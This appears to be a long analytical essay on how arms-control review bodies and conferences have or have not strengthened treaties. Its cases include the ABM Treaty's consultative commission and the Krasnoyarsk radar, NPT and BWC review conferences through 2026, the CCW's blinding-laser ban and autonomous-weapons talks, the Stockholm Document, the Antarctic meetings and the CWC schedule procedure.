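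The treaty's third five-year review followed in Geneva that August. The SCC had run the earlier reviews, but William Burns, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, led the American delegation to this one, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited* reported. Published State Department records show that the Soviet negotiator, Viktor Karpov, conceded a lot in private. Over lunch he admitted that the radar was in the wrong place. He offered to restrict its beam and allow American inspections, and later suggested that the two countries run it together to track objects in deep space, but Burns would accept only demolition.

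The review ended without a joint statement. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the U.S. government declared that it could not conclude START while the radar stood.

In September 1989 Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev wrote to President George H. W. Bush agreeing to dismantle the radar, and Shevardnadze gave Secretary of State James Baker the same assurance. The next month Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar "directly and openly violated" the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). The Soviets had never finished the radar or put it into operation.

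Shevardnadze said that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, and implied that the military had misled it. This seems inconsistent with the memorandum he had signed two years earlier, which called "all other" American accusations biased and contrary to reality but made no such claim about Krasnoyarsk. When he signed it, the leaders probably already understood that the radar was illegal and were trying to get something in return for giving it up.

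### Was the commission too weak, or did Washington stop using it?

Reagan administration officials thought the SCC was the wrong tool. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, said it was a technical forum for ambiguities, but "the problem is violations". He argued that the Carter administration had settled earlier disputes by accepting what the Soviets had done. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger called the commission "an Orwellian memory hole" for American concerns.

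The commission could not force the Soviets to demolish the radar, but the administration had no ready means of doing so either, as Powell's memorandum shows. Inspection powers would not have made much difference, because the two governments agreed on where the radar stood and which way it faced. The strongest American leverage was START, which Gorbachev wanted, and only political leaders could make that treaty depend on the radar.

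Defenders of the SCC blamed the Reagan administration. In late 1986 a former official of the arms control agency argued in *Arms Treaty Foes Distort Soviet Record* (Los Angeles Times) that hard-liners had essentially destroyed the commission because it might disprove their charges. He wrote that Weinberger had ordered Ellis to use it only to accuse the Soviets and had forbidden him to explore questionable practices with them. *Arms Control Discourse*, Everard's thesis on the SCC, adds that the commission signed no agreements in Reagan's first term and attributes this to unwillingness to use it.

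Declassified papers support much of this. In the CIA's *SCC-XXIX Decision Document* (1985), an intelligence official wrote that the executive branch had been "highly fractured" over its plans for the SCC for several years. One dispute concerned a Soviet proposal for a new way to dismantle missile submarines. The State Department wanted to accept it in return for rules on bombers that might have helped resolve another alleged violation. The Pentagon wanted to refuse, partly because a deal would suggest that the United States meant to observe SALT II for years to come. Under their instructions for the 1988 review, American delegates were to avoid technical discussions and argue that a second SCC session that year was unnecessary, although the commission's founding memorandum required two a year.

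The agencies had, however, agreed on an approach to Krasnoyarsk. Many supporters of arms control also thought the Soviets were in the wrong. Krepon names Paul Warnke and Gerard Smith, both former US SALT negotiators, among those who publicly rejected the Soviet position. A more flexible administration might have obtained a freeze or a modified radar, since Karpov was offering nearly that much in 1988. But the building would still have stood, and the Soviets could have re-equipped it later. Podvig and Woolf concede that the American demands may have been too harsh, but think that firmness probably helped to protect the ABM Treaty and secure ratification of the INF Treaty and START.

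Perle's distinction between ambiguities and violations fits the case better than either charge, but it is too simple. The late dismantling of 1976 was also a clear violation, but the Soviets could correct it easily. To correct the violation at Krasnoyarsk, they had to write off a very expensive building, accept a gap in their early warning and admit that they had spent years defending a false story. Commissioners acting on instructions could not make the decision to do all this.

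They could still help prepare for it. Podvig and Woolf credit the SCC with helping both sides agree on what the complaint was about and with exposing the weakness of the Soviet explanation. The contribution was modest because satellite images and the congressional visit supplied much of the same evidence.

### The 1985 understanding on air-defence radars

The SCC had more success with another question about radars. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) says that most American complaints in the treaty's first fifteen years fell into "gray" areas, which the two governments tried to clear up through agreed statements. They signed one in November 1978 to define testing "in an ABM mode", the phrase that had caused trouble over the SA-5 radar. The statement exempted radars that a country built and used only as test instruments.

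The Soviets kept operating air-defence radars at their missile-defence test range at Sary Shagan, so the Americans raised the matter again. On 6 June 1985 the two commissioners signed the Standing Consultative Commission's *Common Understanding* (1985). Each side agreed not to operate air-defence equipment at a test range while it was launching a missile-defence interceptor there or firing a strategic ballistic missile towards the range. If a hostile or unidentified aircraft appeared during a test, a country could switch on its air defences, but it had to notify the other within thirty days and explain why. The rule took effect on signature, without ratification.

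The commissioners signed a second understanding at the same session, related to the 1971 agreement on the risk of nuclear war. An American official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets Sign 2 Arms 'Understandings'* said that the two texts "break no new ground". That slightly understates the radar understanding, which deepened the arms agreement a little by setting a new restriction on how each side ran its tests and requiring each to report exceptions.

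Everard complains that the administration's next non-compliance report, in December 1985, accused the Soviets of a probable violation over these radars without mentioning the understanding. The administration could fairly report earlier conduct, and in 1988 it still objected to two kinds of simultaneous operation that the understanding did not cover. But omitting the understanding hid from the public a case in which the SCC had worked.

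The larger disputes had more influence on policy. Graybeal and Krepon (1988), in *Improving the Utility and Effectiveness of the Standing Consultative Commission*, name unresolved compliance problems such as Krasnoyarsk as one reason Reagan decided in May 1986 to stop observing the SALT limits on offensive weapons.

### How the ABM Treaty ended

The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 raised new questions for the SCC about which states had inherited the treaty and which modern missile defences it covered. The treaty limited defences against strategic missiles but not theatre defences, which protect troops or a region against shorter-range missiles, and it did not define the boundary between the two. By June 1996 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine were negotiating on both questions in the commission, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Standing Consultative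 Commission Session Ends* (1996).

They signed the results in New York in September 1997. Under a memorandum on succession, the four former Soviet republics would together take the Soviet Union's place. Two agreed statements addressed which missile defences the treaty covered. A defence whose interceptors flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second would fall outside the treaty, as long as its owner never tested it against a target that flew faster than 5 kilometres per second or had a range above 3,500 kilometres. The same target limits applied to tests of faster interceptors, but the parties did not agree on whether those systems themselves were legal.

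These agreements never took effect because the United States did not ratify them. Many Republican senators wanted a national missile defence, and some argued that the ABM Treaty had lapsed when the Soviet Union dissolved. A vote against the succession memorandum would have strengthened that argument, and President Clinton never sent the 1997 agreements to the Senate. In 2000 the Russian parliament approved START II, a 1993 treaty on further cuts in long-range weapons, on the condition that the United States ratify the package, so START II stalled as well.

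On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the ABM Treaty ended in June 2002. He argued that the United States needed defences, which the treaty prohibited, against terrorists and hostile states that might acquire missiles. He did not accuse Russia of breaking the treaty. Under Article XIII, the SCC was supposed to consider changes in the strategic situation, and the new threat was plainly such a change. But the American government now wanted to be free of the treaty's limits, and reinterpreting them could not have achieved that.

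The SCC could therefore settle disputes in which both governments wanted to keep a rule and needed to agree on what it meant or how to carry it out. It could also deal with a breach that was easy to correct. It could not make a government undo a deliberate and costly violation, or persuade it to stay in a treaty that no longer served its interests.

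## Have NPT and BWC review conferences strengthened their treaties?

The SCC had two members and could act only when both agreed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) each have more than 180 parties, which hold a review conference roughly every five years. Since 2000 these conferences have produced many political commitments and a small secretariat for the BWC, but no new legal duties.

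### The NPT review cycle

The NPT of 1968 recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and Article VI obliges every party to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament.

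The NPT provides for reviews but gives no specific guidelines for conducting them, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2023). The officials who prepared the first conference, in 1975, worked out arrangements that shaped the later ones. The European Leadership Network's *Organisational matters relating to the postponed Tenth (2020) NPT Review Conference* (2021) adds that the conferences are not UN meetings, since the parties pay for them and adopt their own rules.

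A preparatory committee meets three times before each NPT review conference. Under a decision of 2000, its third session should try to agree on recommendations for the conference. Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball (2025) report in *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* that the 2025 session failed to agree on any, as earlier ones had. The conference itself lasts about four weeks. One main committee covers disarmament, another covers non-proliferation and regional issues, and a third covers peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Delegates can also set up subsidiary bodies for narrower questions. The president then tries to turn their work into a single text that no party will oppose.

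The rules of procedure allow a vote by two-thirds majority, but only after delegates have exhausted every effort to reach consensus and a 48-hour delay has passed. The parties have never adopted a final document by such a vote.

A final document also cannot amend the NPT. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the IAEA's board, and binds only the states that ratify it. Under the International Law Commission's conclusions, a consensus document may still count as an agreement on what the treaty means. The disarmament steps of 2000 arguably qualify, because the parties presented them as ways of implementing Article VI. But governments have treated them as political promises, and the George W. Bush administration said it no longer supported all of them.

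### What became of the 2000 and 2010 promises

In 2000 the NPT parties agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear-weapon states to eliminate their arsenals. The 2005 conference produced no substantive agreement. In 2010 the parties adopted a 64-point action plan, with 22 points on disarmament. Because they disagreed about the previous five years, they adopted only the plan by consensus and left the review of that period as the president's own account.

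The table compares some of the more specific disarmament promises with what followed. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) is the 1996 ban on all nuclear test explosions. Kimball (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, counts nine states that are holding it up by not ratifying it, including the United States, Russia and China.

| Year | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Bring the CTBT into force early | Still not in force in 2026 |
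| 2000 | Negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, if possible within five years | Talks had not begun by 2010, when the action plan called for them again |
| 2000 | Bring START II into force, conclude START III and preserve the ABM Treaty | START II never took effect, START III was never concluded, and the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
| 2010 | Bring New START into force early | In force from February 2011 to February 2026 |
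| 2010 | Hold a conference in 2012 on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | The conference did not take place |
| 2010 | Nuclear-weapon states to report on their disarmament efforts in 2014 | All five submitted reports |

The American and Russian presidents signed New START in April 2010, the month before that year's conference opened, so the parties at the conference were endorsing a bargain that the two governments had already struck. The United States and Russia also cut their arsenals under a 2002 treaty that they negotiated between themselves.

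The 2014 reports are a better example of a conference changing what governments did. The action plan asked the five nuclear-weapon states to agree on a standard form for reporting, and they used common headings. But reporting is a small obligation, and each government decided how much to disclose.

### Failure in 2015 and 2022

The next review conference, in 2015, failed over the unkept promise about the Middle East. Arab states had wanted such a zone for decades, mainly because Israel has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT. The 2015 draft would have had the UN Secretary-General convene the overdue Middle East conference by March 2016. The United States blocked consensus over this proposal, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). Britain and Canada also objected. Israel had no vote at the review conference, but the Middle East conference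 would have been worth little without it.

At the 2022 NPT review conference, Russia objected to references to its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) describes Russia as the only state that blocked agreement that year. The disputed text concerned a war that had begun six months earlier and that the conference had no means of influencing.

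### The Iran paragraph in 2026

The eleventh NPT review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, tried to avoid a last-minute rush by circulating an early "Draft Zero" with 16 preambular and 91 operative paragraphs. According to *The Clock Ticks Down* (Elbahtimy, 2026), delegates in 2022 did not see a comparable draft until the final week.

The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that Viet said he had put forward four versions of the text. Flatoff and Kimball count five, perhaps because they include Draft Zero. They write that the text shrank from 13 pages to eight.

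The final draft had one paragraph in brackets because delegates had not agreed on it. It called for compliance with safeguards and ended by emphasising that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and many Western governments wanted the conference to express concern about this. But the United States and Israel had bombed Iranian nuclear facilities in 2025 and gone to war with Iran again in February 2026. The American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran rejected this and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

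Viet could have put the text to the conference and forced one side to oppose it in public. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) describes this as one of the president's most powerful tools, because no delegation wants to be the only one blocking agreement. Viet chose not to use it, later saying that he wanted to remain neutral. As a result, nobody formally blocked the document. The United States said it would have joined a consensus and blamed Iran for preventing one.

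The Iran paragraph was the immediate obstacle, but removing it might not have been enough. Viet said there were difficulties with more than one section. To placate Russia, he had apparently dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme and the IAEA's five safety principles for Zaporizhzhia, which angered South Korea, Japan and several European governments. Elbahtimy found that the weakened draft had left many of the NPT's usual supporters indifferent to whether it passed.

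The nuclear-weapon states had done much of the weakening. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and importance of their weapons. The final draft no longer included references to no first use, a successor to New START, a halt to producing nuclear material for weapons, or keeping human control over nuclear weapons. It also no longer required the nuclear-weapon states to start disarmament negotiations, or even to pursue discussions urgently, and called only for "constructive dialogue" that could help future talks.

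The United States tried to remove support for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) from the text, but most other parties insisted on keeping it. The final draft still included a statement that nuclear-weapon states needed to ratify the treaty.

### The attempt to save the review-process reforms

Some of the draft concerned the review process. Many states wanted the nuclear-weapon states to present reports on their conduct and answer questions about them. Earlier drafts had asked for an interactive session in every review cycle. According to Elbahtimy, the final draft asked for one only in the next cycle and moved it to a "private plenary", which would probably have excluded civil society and international organisations.

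On the last day, the United States proposed moving paragraphs 37 to 43, which contained these reforms, into a separate decision. Japan supported the idea. Russia opposed it, and China said the conference could not pick one part out of a package. Viet concluded that there was no consensus on this either. According to Chatham House, Iran blocked the decision along with Russia and China. A similar package was nearly agreed at the 2025 preparatory meeting before disputes among nuclear-weapon states, including China, emerged on the final day.

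China's bargaining argument was reasonable, because a government that has conceded something on reporting in return for gains elsewhere will not want its concession adopted alone. But this also means that a dispute over Iran can defeat a modest, unrelated reform.

The parties did agree to hold the next conference in 2031, with preparatory meetings starting in 2028, and rejected a late proposal by the Netherlands and others to hold it a year sooner. The review process will therefore continue on schedule under its existing rules, which most participants have been trying to change.

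### Building transparency into the BWC

The BWC has no inspectors, and its original text contains no system of declarations. A party that suspects another can consult it or complain to the UN Security Council, where the five permanent members have a veto. From the 1980s the review conferences tried to fill part of this gap.

In 1986 the second BWC review conference agreed that governments would exchange information each year on high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. It also asked them to encourage open publication and contact between scientists. The third conference, in 1991, expanded the exchange to cover biological defence programmes, vaccine plants, relevant national laws and any past work on biological weapons.

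These exchanges deepened the agreement because governments were now expected to disclose information that the convention had let them withhold. In its 1992 declaration, Russia acknowledged that the Soviet Union had run a prohibited offensive programme, though Western governments considered the account incomplete. But the duty to declare is political rather than legal. For decades, well under half the parties submitted forms in a typical year, and nobody had the authority to check the forms or penalise governments that did not submit them.

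The 1991 conference also set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. They examined 21 measures, from satellite surveillance to inspections, and reported in 1993. They found that no single measure could settle whether a party was complying, but some combinations could help. Verification is difficult because the same equipment and microbes can be used for medicine, defence or a weapons programme, so an inspector who finds them learns little about their purpose.

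The experts' report led to a special conference in 1994, which created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. Negotiations began in 1995. By spring 2001 the chairman had produced a text of about 200 pages that provided for mandatory declarations, visits to declared sites, investigations of suspected breaches and a permanent organisation.

In July 2001 the United States rejected the text. American officials argued that it would not catch a determined cheat and would expose commercial secrets and biological defence work. Other governments also had serious reservations about parts of it and chose not to go ahead without the country with the largest biotechnology industry. On the last day of the fifth review conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The conference's president suspended the meeting for a year to keep it from collapsing.

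The attempt to negotiate a BWC protocol is the closest either treaty's conferences have come to creating a major new legal duty. The parties moved from voluntary forms to an expert study and then to a negotiation, agreeing a mandate for each. The process took fifteen years and ended when the United States decided that the result was not in its interest. Majority voting could have produced a text in 2001, but it could not have brought the United States into the protocol, which would have bound only the states that ratified it.

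When the fifth conference resumed in 2002, the parties settled for annual meetings on narrower subjects. The sixth conference, in 2006, created the Implementation Support Unit, a Geneva office with an initial staff of three that organises meetings and collects the annual declarations. The unit has no power to inspect anyone, but it gives the BWC some continuity between conferences, which is useful because the treaty has no organisation of its own.

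### The BWC working group in late 2026

The ninth conference, in December 2022, set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate covers seven subjects, including compliance and verification, which governments had barely been able to discuss together since 2001. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), daily reports by the biological weapons specialist Richard Guthrie, describes the mandate as a significant step forward after earlier inconclusive processes.

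The group had hoped to finish in December 2025, but *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (CBW Events, 2025) records that the session ended without a final report. An extra week in February 2026 brought only modest progress, and another week of talks followed in August.

The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, has been marking passages of the draft green if delegates have accepted them in a formal session and yellow if they have accepted them only informally. When the formal session met in August, several delegations refused to confirm passages they had accepted informally, and Meyer asked them what the informal talks were for.

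By the end of that session, 93.5 percent of the text was green or yellow, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft is further from adoption than this figure suggests, because delegates have accepted the green passages only on the assumption that they will accept the whole document, and any of them can still back out. Meyer had also set aside some of the hardest subjects, such as trade sanctions and whether the proposed new bodies should have to work by consensus.

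The draft would create two permanent mechanisms. One would advise the parties on developments in science and technology. The other, which many developing countries care about most, would help countries obtain assistance for peaceful biology under Article X. *BWC Article X* (2025) explains that, without a protocol or an institution, each party decides for itself what Article X requires. Delegates have tried to make the decisions on the two mechanisms match, which shows how closely they link the two issues.

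The draft is much less ambitious on verification than the protocol that failed in 2001. It would set up another working group to discuss the subject. In August the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" arrangements, and delegates spent much of their time on what that group could discuss. If they succeed, the BWC will gain advice, assistance and more discussion, but no inspections.

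Iran and Russia have raised most of the objections at recent sessions. The United States also opposed several passages in August, including one that would let bodies such as the European Union contribute money. Countries still disagree about transfer controls too, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Exporting countries want to keep their right to refuse sales of biological equipment, while importing countries want to be able to challenge refusals.

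The group has five negotiating days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, before it reports to the tenth review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference, is optimistic about December but warned delegates that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie reports that some individual delegates are already wondering whether another forum would serve better, and he suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. If the group narrowly fails to agree in December, the 2027 conference would at least have a detailed text to work from, although the parties never returned to the detailed text they had in 2001.

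### Is consensus worth its price?

Supporters argue that review conferences keep norms alive even when they produce no document. Governments must defend their conduct in front of the other parties. The treaty's obligations remain in force whatever the outcome, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said after the 2026 conference. Smaller groups of parties can also act at the conferences without general agreement. In 2026, 116 parties joined a statement on disarmament education, and the United States, Britain and France endorsed talks on better ways to detect nuclear tests.

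Before the conference, some analysts argued that the parties could do without a consensus document. *The False Binary* (2026), from the London think tank BASIC, made the related argument that an outcome's substance matters more than its form. Elbahtimy calls the case for doing without a document "self-soothing", because three failures in a row show that the parties disagree about what the NPT is for. In *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (2026), Wan thinks that an agreed text would not have addressed the main nuclear dangers, but still regards the failure as a blow and sees a risk that the treaty "simply fades into irrelevance".

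There is little evidence yet that failed conferences cause states to leave. No party has withdrawn from the NPT since North Korea in 2003, although four review conferences have failed in that time. Members benefit mostly from safeguards and their neighbours' restraint, neither of which depends on a conference agreeing a final document. The treaty could still weaken slowly if governments put less effort into it because they think the nuclear powers are ignoring it.

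A weak document can also do harm. Chatham House judged that the 2026 draft significantly weakened earlier commitments, although according to Kimball it would also have reaffirmed the decisions of 1995, when the parties made the NPT permanent, and those of 2000 and 2010. Because the parties adopted no new text, the older, stronger commitments remain the last ones they agreed to. Supporters of disarmament may therefore have lost less than they would have if the parties had adopted the draft in May 2026.

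Critics say that consensus lets any government block an agreement, and the three NPT failures support this. Objections also shape the text well before the last day, because drafters remove whatever they expect a powerful delegation to reject. But a majority vote would not have made the nuclear powers disarm, because a promise that depends on a particular government needs that government's consent under any voting rule. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

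Requiring consensus is harder to defend for decisions about how the parties run their own meetings. A majority of parties could hold a public session on national reports or commission scientific advice without threatening anyone's security, and a government that disliked the session could stay away. Voting on such matters would be an improvement, although a nuclear power that lost a vote might stop cooperating with the wider process.

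Conferences can also adopt a final document that records disagreement. At the time of the 1985 NPT conference, nuclear arsenals were near their Cold War peak, and Israel had bombed an Iraqi reactor four years earlier. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless helped the parties reach consensus. The parties could not agree on the test ban, so the final declaration recorded the majority's regret that no treaty existed and, separately, the dissenting states' view. That worked because both superpowers wanted the conference to succeed. A similar solution might have been possible for the Iran paragraph in 2026, but neither Washington nor Tehran showed much interest in one.

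Review conferences can lead to binding rules when governments negotiate a separate instrument and then ratify it, as the parties to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have done with added protocols. The BWC's parties attempted this in the 1990s. The NPT's parties have mostly asked other forums to negotiate new treaties, and the members of those forums were free to ignore the request.

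## Which review procedures did add binding obligations?

In five other agreements, governments used regular meetings or built-in procedures to turn measures that the original text had left optional into obligations. Four of these additions are legally binding. The fifth, the Stockholm Document of 1986, is a political commitment, but it let governments inspect each other's military exercises, and the inspected government could not refuse.

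### The ban on blinding lasers

The CCW restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, explains that the convention contains general provisions, while annexed protocols restrict particular weapons. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. The first three, from 1980, covered mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, and fragments that X-rays cannot detect.

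The convention set no dates for reviews. Article 8, quoted in the UN's *Final Report of the Review Conference*, let any party request one if no conference had met within ten years of the convention's entry into force. France made the request, and the first review conference opened in Vienna in September 1995.

Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) convened experts on these weapons between 1989 and 1991. In *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now*, Ratnasabapathy (1995) reported that Britain, China, France, Germany, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States were among the countries researching them, but nobody was mass-producing them yet.

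The American position changed just before the conference. On 1 September 1995 Defense Secretary William Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations on a ban. Pentagon officials told Human Rights Watch, which had campaigned on the issue, that this was a major change of policy. Delegates adopted Protocol IV on 13 October. The ICRC summarises it as prohibiting laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses. That is nearly Perry's wording, so the conference apparently turned a limit the Pentagon had set for itself into a rule for all parties to the protocol.

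The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. It bans the use and transfer of these weapons but not research on them, and armies kept their laser rangefinders and target designators. According to an ICRC press release reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), this was the first time since 1868 that a weapon had been banned before it was deployed in battle. That claim needs a small qualification, because Ratnasabapathy reports that the ICRC had earlier named an American soldier, blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker in 1991, as one of the first known victims.

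Any party could have blocked the protocol. The same rule applied to the conference's other main task, strengthening the rules on landmines, which proved harder. According to SIPRI, delegates did not complete this task in Vienna. They adopted a revised mine protocol only on 3 May 1996, and it still permitted anti-personnel mines, which most armies already owned. Governments that wanted a complete ban negotiated one outside the CCW in 1997.

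In 2001, the second review conference extended the convention to civil wars through an amendment that binds the states that ratify it. It also commissioned work that led to Protocol V, on clearing unexploded munitions, in 2003. The parties have added no protocol since. According to a UN summary record, Austria's delegate regretted in 2006 that the third conference had failed to agree on rules for anti-vehicle and similar mines after five years of intensive work. Norway and others then addressed cluster munitions through a separate process. The *2008 Final Document of Convention on Cluster Munitions* (Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, 2008) traces that process through meetings in Lima, Vienna and Wellington to a conference in Dublin, which adopted a ban in May 2008. The United States, Russia and China have not joined the ban.

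### Autonomous weapons at the 2026 conference

The fifth review conference, in 2016, set up a group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. In 2023 the parties asked the group to draft elements of an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a UN transcript.

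Under the report, governments should keep such weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit their targets, area and duration of operation, and be able to deactivate them where feasible. The ICRC complained that the report mostly restated general principles of humanitarian law. It wanted bans on weapons that target people and on weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict.

Governments then had to decide what to do with these elements at the seventh review conference, in Geneva from 16 to 20 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol that year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days a year and a draft by 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The United States wanted a non-binding document,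 with a first version by the end of 2029, arguing that governments could apply it at once and revise it as technology changed.

According to the Japanese news outlet 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), which draws on the adopted final document, the experts will meet for ten days a year to write an instrument of undecided legal status, and will report in 2028. Their report will recommend whether the parties should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. Both the drafting and the recommendation require consensus. Some delegations objected to "negotiate", so the parties settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

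The new mandate goes further than the 2023 one because the experts must now write an instrument, not just collect elements for one. But it adds no obligation yet. The UN's Izumi Nakamitsu called it a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

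The conference's members also could not adopt an agenda or rules of procedure, and they never formally reviewed how the convention was working. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules.

About 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. In October, 163 states had voted in a UN committee to move to negotiations, with five against and nine abstaining. Those five could still block negotiations in any forum that required consensus. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as states did on cluster munitions.

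### From Helsinki to Stockholm

The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 was a political agreement among 35 states, including the United States, Canada, the Soviet Union and almost all of Europe. They agreed, on a voluntary basis, to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops at least 21 days ahead. In the Soviet Union, the commitment applied only within 250 kilometres of the western frontier. The Soviets announced Zapad-81, a very large exercise held in September 1981, but did not say how many troops would take part.

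The Final Act provided for follow-up meetings, where every decision required consensus. The first, in Belgrade in 1977 and 1978, achieved little beyond an agreement to meet again. The second opened in Madrid in 1980 and lasted almost three years, with a long break after Poland's government imposed martial law. Its main military result was a mandate for a separate conference in Stockholm to negotiate measures that would be militarily significant, politically binding and verifiable, and would cover all of Europe as far as the Urals.

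The Stockholm conference ran from January 1984 to September 1986. Afterwards, governments had to give 42 days' notice of land exercises involving at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and publish a calendar of exercises each year. They also had to announce any exercise of more than 75,000 troops up to two years in advance. Observers from the other states could attend exercises of 17,000 troops or more.

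A state that doubted another's conduct could request an inspection. The inspected state had to admit inspectors within 36 hours and let them stay for up to 48 hours. It could not refuse on the ground that the suspicion was baseless, but it did not have to accept more than three inspections a year. The United States carried out the first inspection near Minsk in August 1987.

Any of the 35 governments could have stopped this, and for years the Soviet Union had treated inspection as legalized spying. It changed its position under Gorbachev, who sent Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, to Stockholm in August 1986 to announce the change. The United States protected its interests by keeping independent naval activities out of the agreement. The follow-up meetings produced the mandate and put negotiators in place before Soviet policy changed, but they probably did not cause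 that change.

### The Antarctic meetings

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959. It banned military activity and nuclear explosions on the continent, allowed inspections, and set aside the dispute over territorial claims. It barely covered fishing and did not cover mining. Article IX provided for regular meetings of the consultative parties, which are the original signatories and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica. These parties could recommend further measures, which took effect once every consultative party entitled to take part in the meetings had approved them.

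In 1964 the consultative parties adopted conservation rules for animals and plants, but the last approval did not come until 1982. They negotiated separate treaties for larger subjects. The 1972 seals convention set annual catch limits, including one of 175,000 crabeater seals, before commercial sealing had resumed. A 1980 convention created a commission to manage fishing for krill and other marine life. Scientists advised throughout, mostly through an international committee on Antarctic research that predated the treaty.

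Mining was harder to agree on. In 1988 the consultative parties adopted a convention that would have permitted it under strict conditions, but Australia and France refused to ratify it in 1989, which effectively ended the convention. In October 1991 the parties signed the Madrid Protocol, which bans all mineral activity except scientific research and requires environmental assessments of planned activities.

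All 26 consultative parties at the time had to ratify the ban on Antarctic mining, so any one of them could have blocked it. It took effect in January 1998. American negotiators had hesitated over a permanent ban and won a clause that lets a party leave if the others agree to change the ban but the change doesn't take effect within three years. Nobody was mining in Antarctica, and the expense of mining there made the ban much easier to accept.

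Detailed rules now change more quickly. Most amendments to the protocol's technical annexes take effect a year after a meeting adopts them unless a consultative party objects or asks for more time. A government therefore has to act to stop an amendment, whereas in 1964 it could delay one for years by doing nothing.

### New nerve agents on the chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not the text names it. Its three schedules list chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. Schedule 1, the strictest, covers chemicals with almost no peaceful use. A party may hold at most one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.

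An ordinary amendment to the CWC fails if a single party votes against it, and the parties that vote for it must then ratify it. Changes to the schedules can follow a simplified procedure if they are technical or administrative:

1. A party proposes a change, and the head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the convention, has up to 60 days to evaluate it.
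2. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation.
3. If the council recommends the change and no party objects within another 90 days, it is approved.
4. If a party objects, the conference of all the parties decides, by two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus.
5. The change binds every party 180 days after the OPCW announces its approval.

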